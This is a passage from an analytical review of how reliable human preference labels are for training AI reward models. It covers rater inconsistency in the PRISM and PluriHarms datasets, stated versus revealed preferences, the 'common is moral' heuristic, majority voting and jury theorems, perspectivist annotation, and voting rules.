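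| A preference constructed on the spot | Reword the item and keep its meaning | The answer changes with the wording |
| A different reading of the question | Compare groups of raters who otherwise score alike | One group scores particular items differently |

They recommend dropping non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking questions more carefully where wording affects the answers, and rewriting instructions that raters interpret differently. Only the labels that remain after these steps should go to methods designed to represent disagreement. Otherwise, a developer may model confusion as a difference in values.

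The repetition test is cheap, since repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. But it can't easily tell a person with no view from a person with a mixed one. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that most people carry many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind first. Suppose 70 percent of a rater's considerations favor the validating reply, and the rater answers from one of them at random each time. Their two answers will agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for a rater who guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20, luck alone typically moves a guesser's agreement rate by about 11 percentage points, so the test would often fail to distinguish the two raters. Raters may also repeat an answer because they remember it, and someone who always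 reads "helpful" as "supportive" will pass the test perfectly.

### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries talked to chatbots and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the two scores as an inconsistency.

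In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 percent) had such a gap, and 26.6 percent of raters produced at least one. The average gap among these pairs was 34 points. In PluriHarms, all 14 pairs had a gap for at least some raters, and 91 percent of raters produced at least one.

These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater mostly gave different scores to different answers, which is not a contradiction. An appendix reports a much higher rate, 55 percent of about 44,000 PRISM pairs. PRISM raters scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to the same prompt, and a gap between their scores is an ordinary preference.

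The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person rated the same model's same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 points and then 15. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, because they could not think of any preference the content might engage. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person scored a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a middling score for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like real ambivalence.

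Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the cases about values. They take this pattern as a sign that their categories capture something real, but it is partly built in, because one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. The 57 percent share of non-attitudes covers only inconsistent cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many labels in the whole dataset lack a view behind them. Random scores for greetings do little harm, and only four of the 44 cases concerned values, where the researchers think the problem matters most.

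PluriHarms is more informative about values, but its raters never saw the same prompt twice, so what the gaps in their scores show depends on whether the similar prompts were equivalent. The detailed analysis lists seven pairs (the figure of 14 may count each pair in both orders) and 673 cases in which one person rated both prompts. In 240 of those cases, or 36 percent, the scores were at least 15 points apart. At that rate, about 95 percent of people rating seven pairs would have at least one such gap, so the figure of 91 percent adds little.

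Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs were not equivalent. In one pair, both requests were about winning children's trust online, but one concerned children under 12 and the other concerned teenagers. In another, both questions were about self-injury, but only one included avoiding the risks as the reason for asking. A careful rater could well score such prompts 15 points apart. In 106 of the 240 cases, the rater did so in the direction the researchers considered correct, but the headline figure still includes these cases as inconsistencies.

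That leaves three pairs classed as equivalent. For these, about 17 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two prompts, and another 12 or 13 percent differed by 16 to 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to push the reactor's power up while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to see what view of harm would produce both scores. Inattention is a less likely explanation than usual, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks. Still, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and some of the decisions are debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, only one prompt says "without exploiting them", and only the other asks for detailed steps. So the evidence supports only the claim that wording changed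 a substantial minority of harm scores by a lot on three pairs of prompts.

### Which raters to remove

A developer might remove unreliable raters, and this can change what the data appear to show. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, a small number typical of RLHF, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts.

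According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11 percent. The higher percentage seems to also count the 11 prompts whose verdict changed when the panels came only from the *less* consistent half. Some verdicts near the 50-point line would also change between any two random panels of five.

The more serious difficulty is how the researchers measured consistency. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme they then calculated

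$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A low value means the rater gave similar scores to different prompts on the same theme. Suppose a theme contains a mild request and a severe one. Someone who gives both 90 has no variance within the theme, while someone who gives them 40 and 90 has a lot, even if both would repeat their scores exactly a week later. A rater who notices degrees of harm can therefore do worse on this measure.

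This may help explain why Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They take the gap to mean that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. It could also arise because people who condemn nearly everything on a theme look consistent. Either way, a developer who filters for consistency makes the resulting model stricter, and should have a reason for that other than data quality. The researchers found no demographic or psychological trait that usefully predicted who would be inconsistent, and they leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

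### What people say they want and what they reward

Asking people directly what matters to them might avoid the problem of unreliable ratings. PRISM lets us compare people's stated priorities with their ratings, because its raters scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity before they talked to the chatbots. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same prompt to estimate how much each measurable feature of an answer added to its score.

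Length affected scores most. An answer one standard deviation longer than the competing answers got 5.56 more points, with other features and the model held constant. Closeness to the topic of the prompt added 3.69 points and lists and headings added 1.93, while refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14. Phrases expressing caution added 0.05 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the same people had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

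The median answer had only 57 words, and at that length a longer answer often contains more of what the person asked for. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual, so their preference for them doesn't show that they wanted length itself. The caution measure counted phrases, such as reminders to consult a professional, and the number of these phrases had almost no relation to how safe raters thought an answer was. A person can care a great deal about safety and see no value in another such reminder.

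The weights were also poor predictors. Later in each conversation, raters scored two answers from the same model. Weights estimated from the opening answers correctly predicted the preferred one in 54.8 percent of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a hard test, since two answers from one model tend to be alike and the features did not include whether an answer was true. Still, most of what decided these choices remains unexplained, and some of it may have been chance.

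On average, people who called a quality important did not give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. But stated priorities were informative when Chen and colleagues measured qualities by what other raters perceived. For example, people who cared relatively more about creativity tended to give higher scores to models that others found creative. This pattern disappeared when priorities were matched to the wrong qualities. Concrete requests were more informative about length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less.

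Raters also seem to have had some lasting tastes. The weight they put on length varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.17, around an average of 0.23 (in units of each person's own spread of scores). If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. But half a dozen conversations per person were far too few to identify those people. Weights estimated from two halves of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated, and simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real. A rater who holds a lasting view can therefore still fail a consistency check if there is too little data about them.

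In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people who handle email at work pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft. The emails varied in urgency, difficulty of writing, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Across 750 choices, people preferred help with emails that were hard to write, and urgency made no difference on average. Yet when the same people ranked the four factors afterwards, they put urgency first.

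Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. People ranked urgency and effort nearly level, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Averages may also hide some of urgency's effect, because people wanted help with urgent emails more when the emails were routine than when they were novel, although this interaction was not statistically significant. Weights based on people's rankings predicted 57.7 percent of the choices, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on choices. The choice-based weights predicted 27 more of the 750 choices than the ranking-based weights did, and it probably helped that they were derived from the same people's choices.

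The two studies show that asking people what matters in general is a poor substitute for asking them to judge a particular answer, so an abstract questionnaire is a weak way to find out what they would endorse. Neither study shows that people's choices reflect their views better than their statements do, since someone who ranks urgency first may be describing how they think they should use an AI.

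### Inferring what is right from what is common

A rater can firmly and consistently hold a view that they formed by assuming that what most people do is acceptable. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested for this assumption in nine experiments. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and either keeps it or puts it toward something that benefits the whole group. The researchers varied the number of generous and selfish players, and asked participants how moral each choice was and whether it deserved a penalty.

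Participants judged generosity more moral than selfishness overall. But they judged either behavior more moral and less deserving of punishment when most players chose it than when few did. They also judged common behavior more quickly. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), a press release about the study, the commonness of selfishness also affected how willing participants were to pay to punish it. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, called the underlying idea flawed logic that confuses facts with values.

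Part of the effect may be reasonable, because a player who contributes when everyone else keeps their money is being exploited, which makes keeping it easier to excuse. But this doesn't explain why participants thought less of generosity when it was rare, since a lone contributor gives up more for the group than one among many.

The same association appears in surveys. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, used answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviors, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behavior was more common tended to find it more justified. Individuals also tended to be more lenient about the behaviors they thought were more common than about the others. The association was somewhat stronger among less religious people, as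 the researchers had predicted, reasoning that less religious people take fewer moral judgments from religious authorities.

A survey can't establish whether commonness affects approval or approval affects commonness. People who see nothing wrong with casual sex may have friends who agree, and so overestimate how common it is. Approval also makes behavior more common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025), a survey in 90 societies, found a correlation of 0.84 between commonness and appropriateness across 150 everyday behaviors, but there too the cause could run either way. The experiments are better evidence that commonness affects what people judge to be right, because the researchers controlled how common each choice was. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023), a review of research on how people learn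 social rules, also concludes that children and adults conflate what is common with what is required, and that the evidence is more than correlational.

None of these studies involved people rating chatbot answers, so their relevance to preference labels is an inference. If the habit carries over, a rater may judge leniently an answer that recommends a bit of tax evasion because "everyone does it". Raters would then be a weak check on a base model that has learned to repeat what is common. For customs, though, commonness is a good reason. Whether a guest should take off their shoes depends largely on what people there do.

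### When errors cancel and when they don't

Defenders of ratings can accept most of this evidence and reply that noise averages out over the tens of thousands of labels a reward model learns from. This is largely right when errors are random. Suppose 80 percent of people with a view prefer one answer, and 40 percent of raters have no view and pick at random. The answer then wins $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 68$ percent of comparisons. It still comes out ahead, but the gap between the two answers' scores under the Bradley–Terry model falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The result could be worse when a reward model has to trade this preference off against another that raters expressed more reliably.

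The reply fails when people without a view tend to pick the same answer. Suppose 60 percent of people have a view, and 60 percent of those prefer the shorter of two answers. The rest usually pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, and choose the shorter only 30 percent of the time. The shorter answer then wins just $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 48$ percent of comparisons, even though most people with a view prefer it. Collecting more labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

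PluriHarms appears to contain examples of both situations. 22 percent of raters scored the two prompts about finding software weaknesses more than 30 points apart, but the prompts' averages were 48 and 49, so shifts in opposite directions canceled. The two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. If those requests were equivalent, their wording shifted raters' scores in a shared direction, and averaging did not remove the difference.

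Developers often have only one rater judge each comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT. Any averaging then happens across prompts, inside the reward model. Errors that have nothing to do with the content tend to cancel there too, but an error that goes with a recognizable feature, such as length or a soothing tone, can survive in the scores. (Combining several raters' labels on one item raises further problems, which the next section takes up.)

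*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a possible source of shared error, the condition raters are in while they work. Raters who spend their days on distressing material might come to favor replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by $\delta$, the overall share who choose it becomes

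$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the share without the effect. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many raters there are and even if they never influence each other. The score gap is only 0.12. But at the penalty weight OpenAI used for InstructGPT, full optimization would turn even odds into odds of about 400 to 1.

Shared working conditions would also make raters' errors correlated. This makes a large workforce less informative than its size suggests, though it does not increase the average shift. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, each label provides $1/(1 + 199 \times 0.1)$ as much information as an independent one, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much as 48 independent raters.

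The numbers are illustrative, and the paper presents the idea as a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who screen violent and abusive material, and little is known about strain among people who compare chatbot replies. The proposed audit would check whether labels drift over a working session or over months, and whether the drift follows the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Stable labels would weaken the hypothesis. Outsiders could test only the finished models, by checking whether excessive comforting occurs mainly in replies to prompts about loss or crisis. They could not identify the cause, since a company may have deliberately trained its model to comfort people.

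Another defense of ratings is that RLHF works well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that the errors may be harmless in ordinary use, or that models may learn to ignore them. They add that the success may be partly an illusion, because developers often evaluate models with the same kind of ratings they used for training. Checking how often raters agree would not reveal the errors they share either.

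## When a majority label is evidence that a judgment is correct

Developers who don't trust a single rater often ask several people to judge the same item and keep the answer that most of them give. If three of five raters call a comment toxic, the dataset lists it as toxic and omits the other two votes. Researchers commonly call the result "ground truth" and use it to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories.

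Developers reduce votes to a majority label largely for convenience. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) explains that standard training compares a model's guess with one correct answer per example, so when five people label an example, someone has to turn their answers into one. Training on the split of votes instead takes a one-line change to the code, but companies had built their labeling platforms around single answers, and most developers kept using them.

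Training a model on each rater's separate label instead of the majority vote doesn't remove the majority's influence. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that if such a model can give only one answer per comment, it makes the fewest errors by predicting what the largest group would say. Reward models also combine raters' votes, though by Borda count.

### What a vote adds when errors are independent

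The best argument for majority labels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each rater picks the correct one with probability $p$, and one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority of eleven raters is then right with probability

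$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ of the eleven raters are right, and $\binom{11}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ are right. If each rater is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such raters, it is right about 98 percent of the time. The panels that label training data are usually smaller, so they gain less from taking the majority label. With three raters the majority is right about 65 percent of the time, and with five about 68 percent.

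If each rater is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2 percent. Adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right only if each rater is right more than half the time. You can't tell from the votes whether that is true, because they split about 60 to 40 whether raters are right 60 percent of the time or 40 percent.

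### When raters share a mistake

Raters who never meet can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists causes of error that voters can share, including evidence, concepts and distractions such as noise or heat. In the case of the brother's debt, for example, all ten raters had only the writer's side of the story. Keeping their votes secret would stop them from copying each other, but it would not give them the brother's side.

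Working conditions can also give workers shared reasons to choose the same label. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on how people label data, reports that workers increasingly check labels suggested by an AI model instead of writing their own, and tend to confirm any suggestion that looks plausible. Workers who fear losing pay also give the answer they think the client wants. Five votes may then largely repeat one opinion, either the model's or the client's.

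For example, suppose three quarters of questions are straightforward, and each rater gets them right 70 percent of the time. The other quarter are misleading, perhaps because of a popular misconception, and each rater gets them right 30 percent of the time. Raters are then right 60 percent of the time overall. If their errors were independent across all questions, as Condorcet's result assumes, a majority of eleven would be right 75 percent of the time. Here it is right 71 percent of the time, and no panel of any size does better than 75 percent. On the misleading questions, a majority of eleven is right only 8 percent of the time, and larger panels do even worse. Votes split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of question, so a clear majority is not evidence that a question is straightforward.

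The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this. If circumstances lead raters toward the truth more often than away from it, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which circumstances favor the truth, plus half the share on which they favor neither side. After the first few raters, a developer may therefore gain more by giving raters better information, or by recruiting people who would make different mistakes, than by adding more people of the same kind.

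Developers can also give more accurate raters more weight. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among raters, trace this approach to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rate together. The method can start from the majority labels, estimate how often each rater departs from them, recompute the labels with more weight on the raters who seem reliable, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. If errors are independent, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. One rater who is right 90 percent of the time then outweighs five who are each right 60 percent of the time.

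This works well when a few careless people are spoiling the data, but badly when a few experts disagree with everyone else, because reliability is measured only against other people's votes and the experts look unreliable. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied a related technique to preference learning and stated the assumption it needs, which is that most raters share one idea of good behavior. They simulated crowds of 7 to 15 raters judging a walking robot, with error rates mostly between 15 and 40 percent. In most cases, weighted labels led to better robot behavior than majority labels, especially when some raters were much better than others. The researchers knew which behavior was better because they had written the reward themselves.

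### What could make a moral label right

Condorcet's theorem applies only if one answer is correct regardless of how the vote goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this doesn't require moral realism. A constructivist can accept this condition if a suitable procedure settled the standard before the raters voted. A relativist can accept it too, since a community can misapply its own standards. But if "correct" means only "what these raters prefer", the theorem doesn't apply, because their votes determine the correct answer instead of providing evidence of it.

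The raters also have to be answering the same question. In the encyclopedia's example, some voters in a presidential election may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good, while others judge which would best satisfy people's preferences. Raters who interpret "helpful" differently may likewise be answering different questions.

Even if a moral question has a correct answer, the theorem supports the majority only if raters are right more often than wrong. A developer can check this for arithmetic by mixing in problems with known answers, but the answer key for a moral question would be someone else's moral judgment. There is also reason to expect raters to share errors, such as judging behavior more leniently because it is common.

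Moral agreement can still be evidence that a judgment is correct. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to torture a dog for fun, including people with very different religions, interests and upbringings, and the judgment holds up when people argue about it. Both facts make a shared error less likely. A four-to-one vote among contractors who read the same instructions is much weaker evidence against a shared error.

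### Majority rule as a fair way to decide

People also defend majority rule without claiming that majorities tend to be right. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, lets one extra vote break a tie, and never turns against an option because it gained support. None of these conditions depends on whether voters are right, so the argument is just as strong when they are right 40 percent of the time, or when there is no right answer. Members of an online forum can reasonably vote on whether to allow swearing, even if they all think it is a matter of taste.

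Researchers who call a majority label ground truth rely on Condorcet's defense, while a company that says it follows its community's standards relies on something like May's. These defenses can lead to opposite policies, because better judges should get more weight if the aim is truth, but votes should count equally if the aim is fairness. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others but opposes letting them rule. He argues that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who the better judges are, so the people they excluded could rightly object.

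The fairness defense applies to people deciding how they will live together, but contractors labeling comments for a company usually decide for strangers. Majority voting also disadvantages permanent minorities. Suppose 20 percent of raters belong to a group whose members all recognize a phrase as a threat against them, and nobody else does. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will label the phrase as threatening only about 6 percent of the time. May's conditions also don't account for how much people care, so the vote of someone the phrase threatens counts the same as that of someone who finds it mildly rude.

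### How much raters disagree

*Jury Learning* used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. When every rating of 1 or more counted as "toxic", raters disagreed with each other 35.9 percent of the time. The dataset's creators had balanced it, so the rate for ordinary comments may be lower. Gordon and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the measured performance of toxicity classifiers fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, once the test properly counted raters outside the majority.

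They then trained a standard classifier, which gives one score per comment, and compared its scores with each rater's own ratings. On average, its scores were off by 0.83 points for Asian raters, 0.87 for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters. The single score matched some groups' judgments better than others', but that by itself isn't evidence about whose judgments were correct.

Raters also disagree about which requests to an AI system are harmful, and in PluriHarms some majority verdicts depended on who was on the panel.

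*Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) studied moral language in 35,108 tweets. Twenty-three trained raters had marked which moral values, such as fairness or loyalty, each tweet expressed, and most tweets had three or four raters. Agreement was low to moderate, and lowest for authority, loyalty and purity. A standard language model predicted individual raters' labels with an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 (F1 penalizes both missed labels and false ones). Adding a component that learned each rater's habits raised the score to 72.8.

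So part of the disagreement was predictable, not random error. But a predictable habit doesn't necessarily reflect a moral perspective. A simpler version that learned only how readily each rater used each label accounted for 4.2 of the 10.2 points gained. Someone who marks "purity" on slight evidence may just interpret the instructions more broadly. Raters also had to judge which values a tweet expressed, and people with the same morals can read an ambiguous tweet differently.

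Demographic groups explain less of the disagreement between raters than one might expect. In *Jury Learning*, the average error in predicting a rater's scores was 0.90 points for the standard classifier. It fell to 0.81 when the model was given the rater's demographic groups, and to 0.61 when it was also given the rater's identity. Xu and Jurgens report that group identity matters for some tasks and hardly at all for others. They also cite a study in which raters contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four tasks, so some disagreement between people comes from the inconsistency of individual raters.

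### Keeping disagreement in the data

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among raters can be information to keep rather than error to remove. *The Consensus Trap*, a review by Munir and colleagues, argues strongly for it. Its central claim is that treating disagreement as noise erases real differences in experience, especially those of marginalized groups, and that institutions choose to do this rather than being forced to for technical reasons. The review is good evidence that many researchers have documented such problems, but it can't show how often majority labels are wrong, because Munir and colleagues grouped papers by theme and did not compare labels with any standard. They also searched for terms such as "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which tend to turn up papers sympathetic to the view.

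Perspectivism comes in a weak and a strong form. Weak perspectivists keep track of who gave which label and may weight raters differently, but still produce one label. Strong perspectivists keep the whole spread of answers and train the model to predict that spread or each group's answer. Sirotkina's own classifier, which takes the strong form, learned from about 82,000 ratings of political images by 5,575 US adults and predicts which groups will view a new image more favorably.

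Sirotkina links each form to a view about truth. Weak perspectivism assumes that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it, while strong perspectivism assumes that several answers are valid and that correctness depends on the group. But a developer can adopt the method without accepting the view of truth linked to it. For example, a moral realist can predict that 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another will find a joke offensive, because that is a claim about prevalence.

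Jury learning applies the idea to decisions. A developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, three of the twelve Black. The system draws matching raters from the dataset and predicts how each would score a new comment, based on the comment's text and the rater's past labels and groups. It averages the twelve predictions, repeats the process with many other juries that fit the description, and takes the median result as its verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict. Suppose an average above 1 counts as toxic, and members of one group would score a comment 0.8 on average while members of another would score it 1.6. The verdict changes to toxic when the second group gets its fourth seat.

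Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyze the choices of 16. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74 percent White. The juries changed 14 percent of the classifier's decisions, which is evidence that the choice of raters matters in practice. The study had no standard of correctness apart from the juries, so it can't show that the changed decisions had been mistakes. Jury learning also gives whoever picks the jury a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues describe its benefits "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but someone else could use its search for juries that would reverse a verdict to get the result they want.

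### Whose opinions reward models favor

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tried to work out whose opinions reward models reflect. Elle gave seven public reward models survey questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and recorded the score each model gave to every possible answer. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

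How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mainly on the model. But the models largely matched the same groups better, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of groups. They most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Elle also found that models sometimes scored stereotyped answers highest, though the stereotypes varied by model. Telling a model which group to represent did not correct its leanings.

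The consistent ranking may not mean that the models favor Southern opinions. If a reward model scores every answer about equally, its percentages will be nearly equal too, and they will resemble those of whichever groups are most divided. The study also doesn't show that the pattern came from the raters, because reward models start out as language models and keep tendencies from their training text. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that a single set of scores matches some groups' opinions more closely than others'.

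### Error preserved as a viewpoint

Critics of perspectivism worry that it protects mistakes, such as the belief that Lyon is the capital of France. Sirotkina shares this concern and warns that strong perspectivism may model noise as perspective when applied to factual tasks.

Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, reply that a good system should first recognize whether a question has more than one valid answer. They give two reasons why it might. Some inputs are ambiguous because information is missing. For example, whether a comment containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed is hateful depends on who wrote it, and the remedy is to find out. Other inputs are clear, but people judge them differently. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether an age group can be a target of hate speech. Their example of an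 input with only one valid answer is an open call to exclude a group from society.

Perspectivists can add that majority voting preserves errors too, and makes them harder to find. If three of five raters share a misconception, majority voting records their mistake as ground truth and discards the two votes that might have exposed it. If the dataset keeps all five labels, someone can investigate the disagreement later, for instance by repeating the question or asking raters for their reasons.

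That is a good case for keeping the data, but it doesn't settle what a model should output, since a stable answer can still be wrong. This is hardest for moral questions. Suppose a group consistently sees nothing wrong with insulting an ethnic minority. Calling this either a valid perspective or an error takes a side in the dispute between relativists and realists. Khurana and colleagues' example of a call for exclusion also depends on a moral judgment, even if most readers share it. Xu and Jurgens observe that researchers in this field mostly use fairness tests to describe how well models represent each group, without arguing for how well they should.

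### Counting reasons instead of verdicts

A vote on verdicts also discards the raters' reasons, and the majority verdict can conflict with the reasons most raters accept. Suppose three raters agree that the writer may cut the brother off only if he broke a serious promise and could have paid. The first rater believes both conditions hold, the second believes only that the promise was serious, and the third believes only that he could have paid. Each condition then has majority support, yet two of the three raters conclude that the writer may not cut him off.

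In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to combine commenters' reasons. They took 600 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model checked each comment for descriptions of harm, intent, empathy and an apology. It also graded the comment's reasoning, and better-reasoned comments got more weight. A fixed set of rules then turned the combined results into a verdict. For example, intentional harm meant that the person asking was in the wrong.

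The result differed from Reddit's verdict in 62 percent of cases and was usually stricter. The researchers report that independent human evaluators agreed with their system 86 percent of the time. But Reddit's verdict comes from the single most upvoted comment, so the study did not compare reasoning with a true majority. The system uses software for solving logical constraints, but the published procedure amounts to a weighted majority vote on each of the four points. The moral judgment now depends on whoever writes the rules and grades the arguments rather than on the crowd, so the extra strictness may also come from the rules, which the researchers wrote.

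### Choosing the voting rule deliberately

With more than two options, "what most people want" can be undefined. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
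| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the results form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, and B comes first. The same rankings therefore produce a different winner under each rule.

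No other voting rule avoids the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, any rule that meets three conditions must simply follow one person's ranking. The conditions are that the rule turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and orders A and B using only how each person ranks those two. Most voting rules, including Borda count, don't meet the last condition.

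Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a rule openly instead of inheriting one from their training software, and should also decide who votes. A company could survey a representative sample of the people its system affects, or let those people elect or appoint representatives, and someone would have to speak for small children and animals. On a divided question, the rule could pick several answers for the system to present together. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They also argue that feedback from more diverse people should be more accurate on factual questions. This is Condorcet's argument, and it depends on his conditions. Their stronger point for moral questions is that people may accept a result more readily if they had a say in it and know how the votes were combined.

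### The surprisingly popular answer

Another method tries to recover the truth even when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person to answer a question and forecast how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people forecast. In their example, the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and most people say yes. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will get it wrong, while those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people forecast.

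The same thing can happen with knuckle cracking. Suppose 90 percent of people would believe that it causes arthritis if it did, and 65 percent believe it even though it doesn't. People know these two figures but not which situation they are in. Someone who thinks the claim is true with probability $q$ should forecast that the share of people saying yes will be

$$0.90\,q + 0.65\,(1-q)$$

Suppose 90 percent of people would say yes if the claim were true, and 65 percent would if it were false. A believer who is 80 percent sure of the claim forecasts that 85 percent will say yes, and a doubter who gives it a 45 percent chance forecasts about 76 percent. If the claim is false, 65 believers and 35 doubters vote, and their average forecast is about 82 percent yes. "No" gets 35 percent of the votes against a forecast of 18 percent, so the method picks "no" although most people said yes. If the claim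 were true, the yes vote would be 90 percent, and "yes" would beat the forecasts because they all fall between 65 and 90 percent.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent on state capitals but only 14 percent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split fairly evenly. On expensive art, majority vote did worse than the average professional. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognizing that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted this shared knowledge once for every voter.

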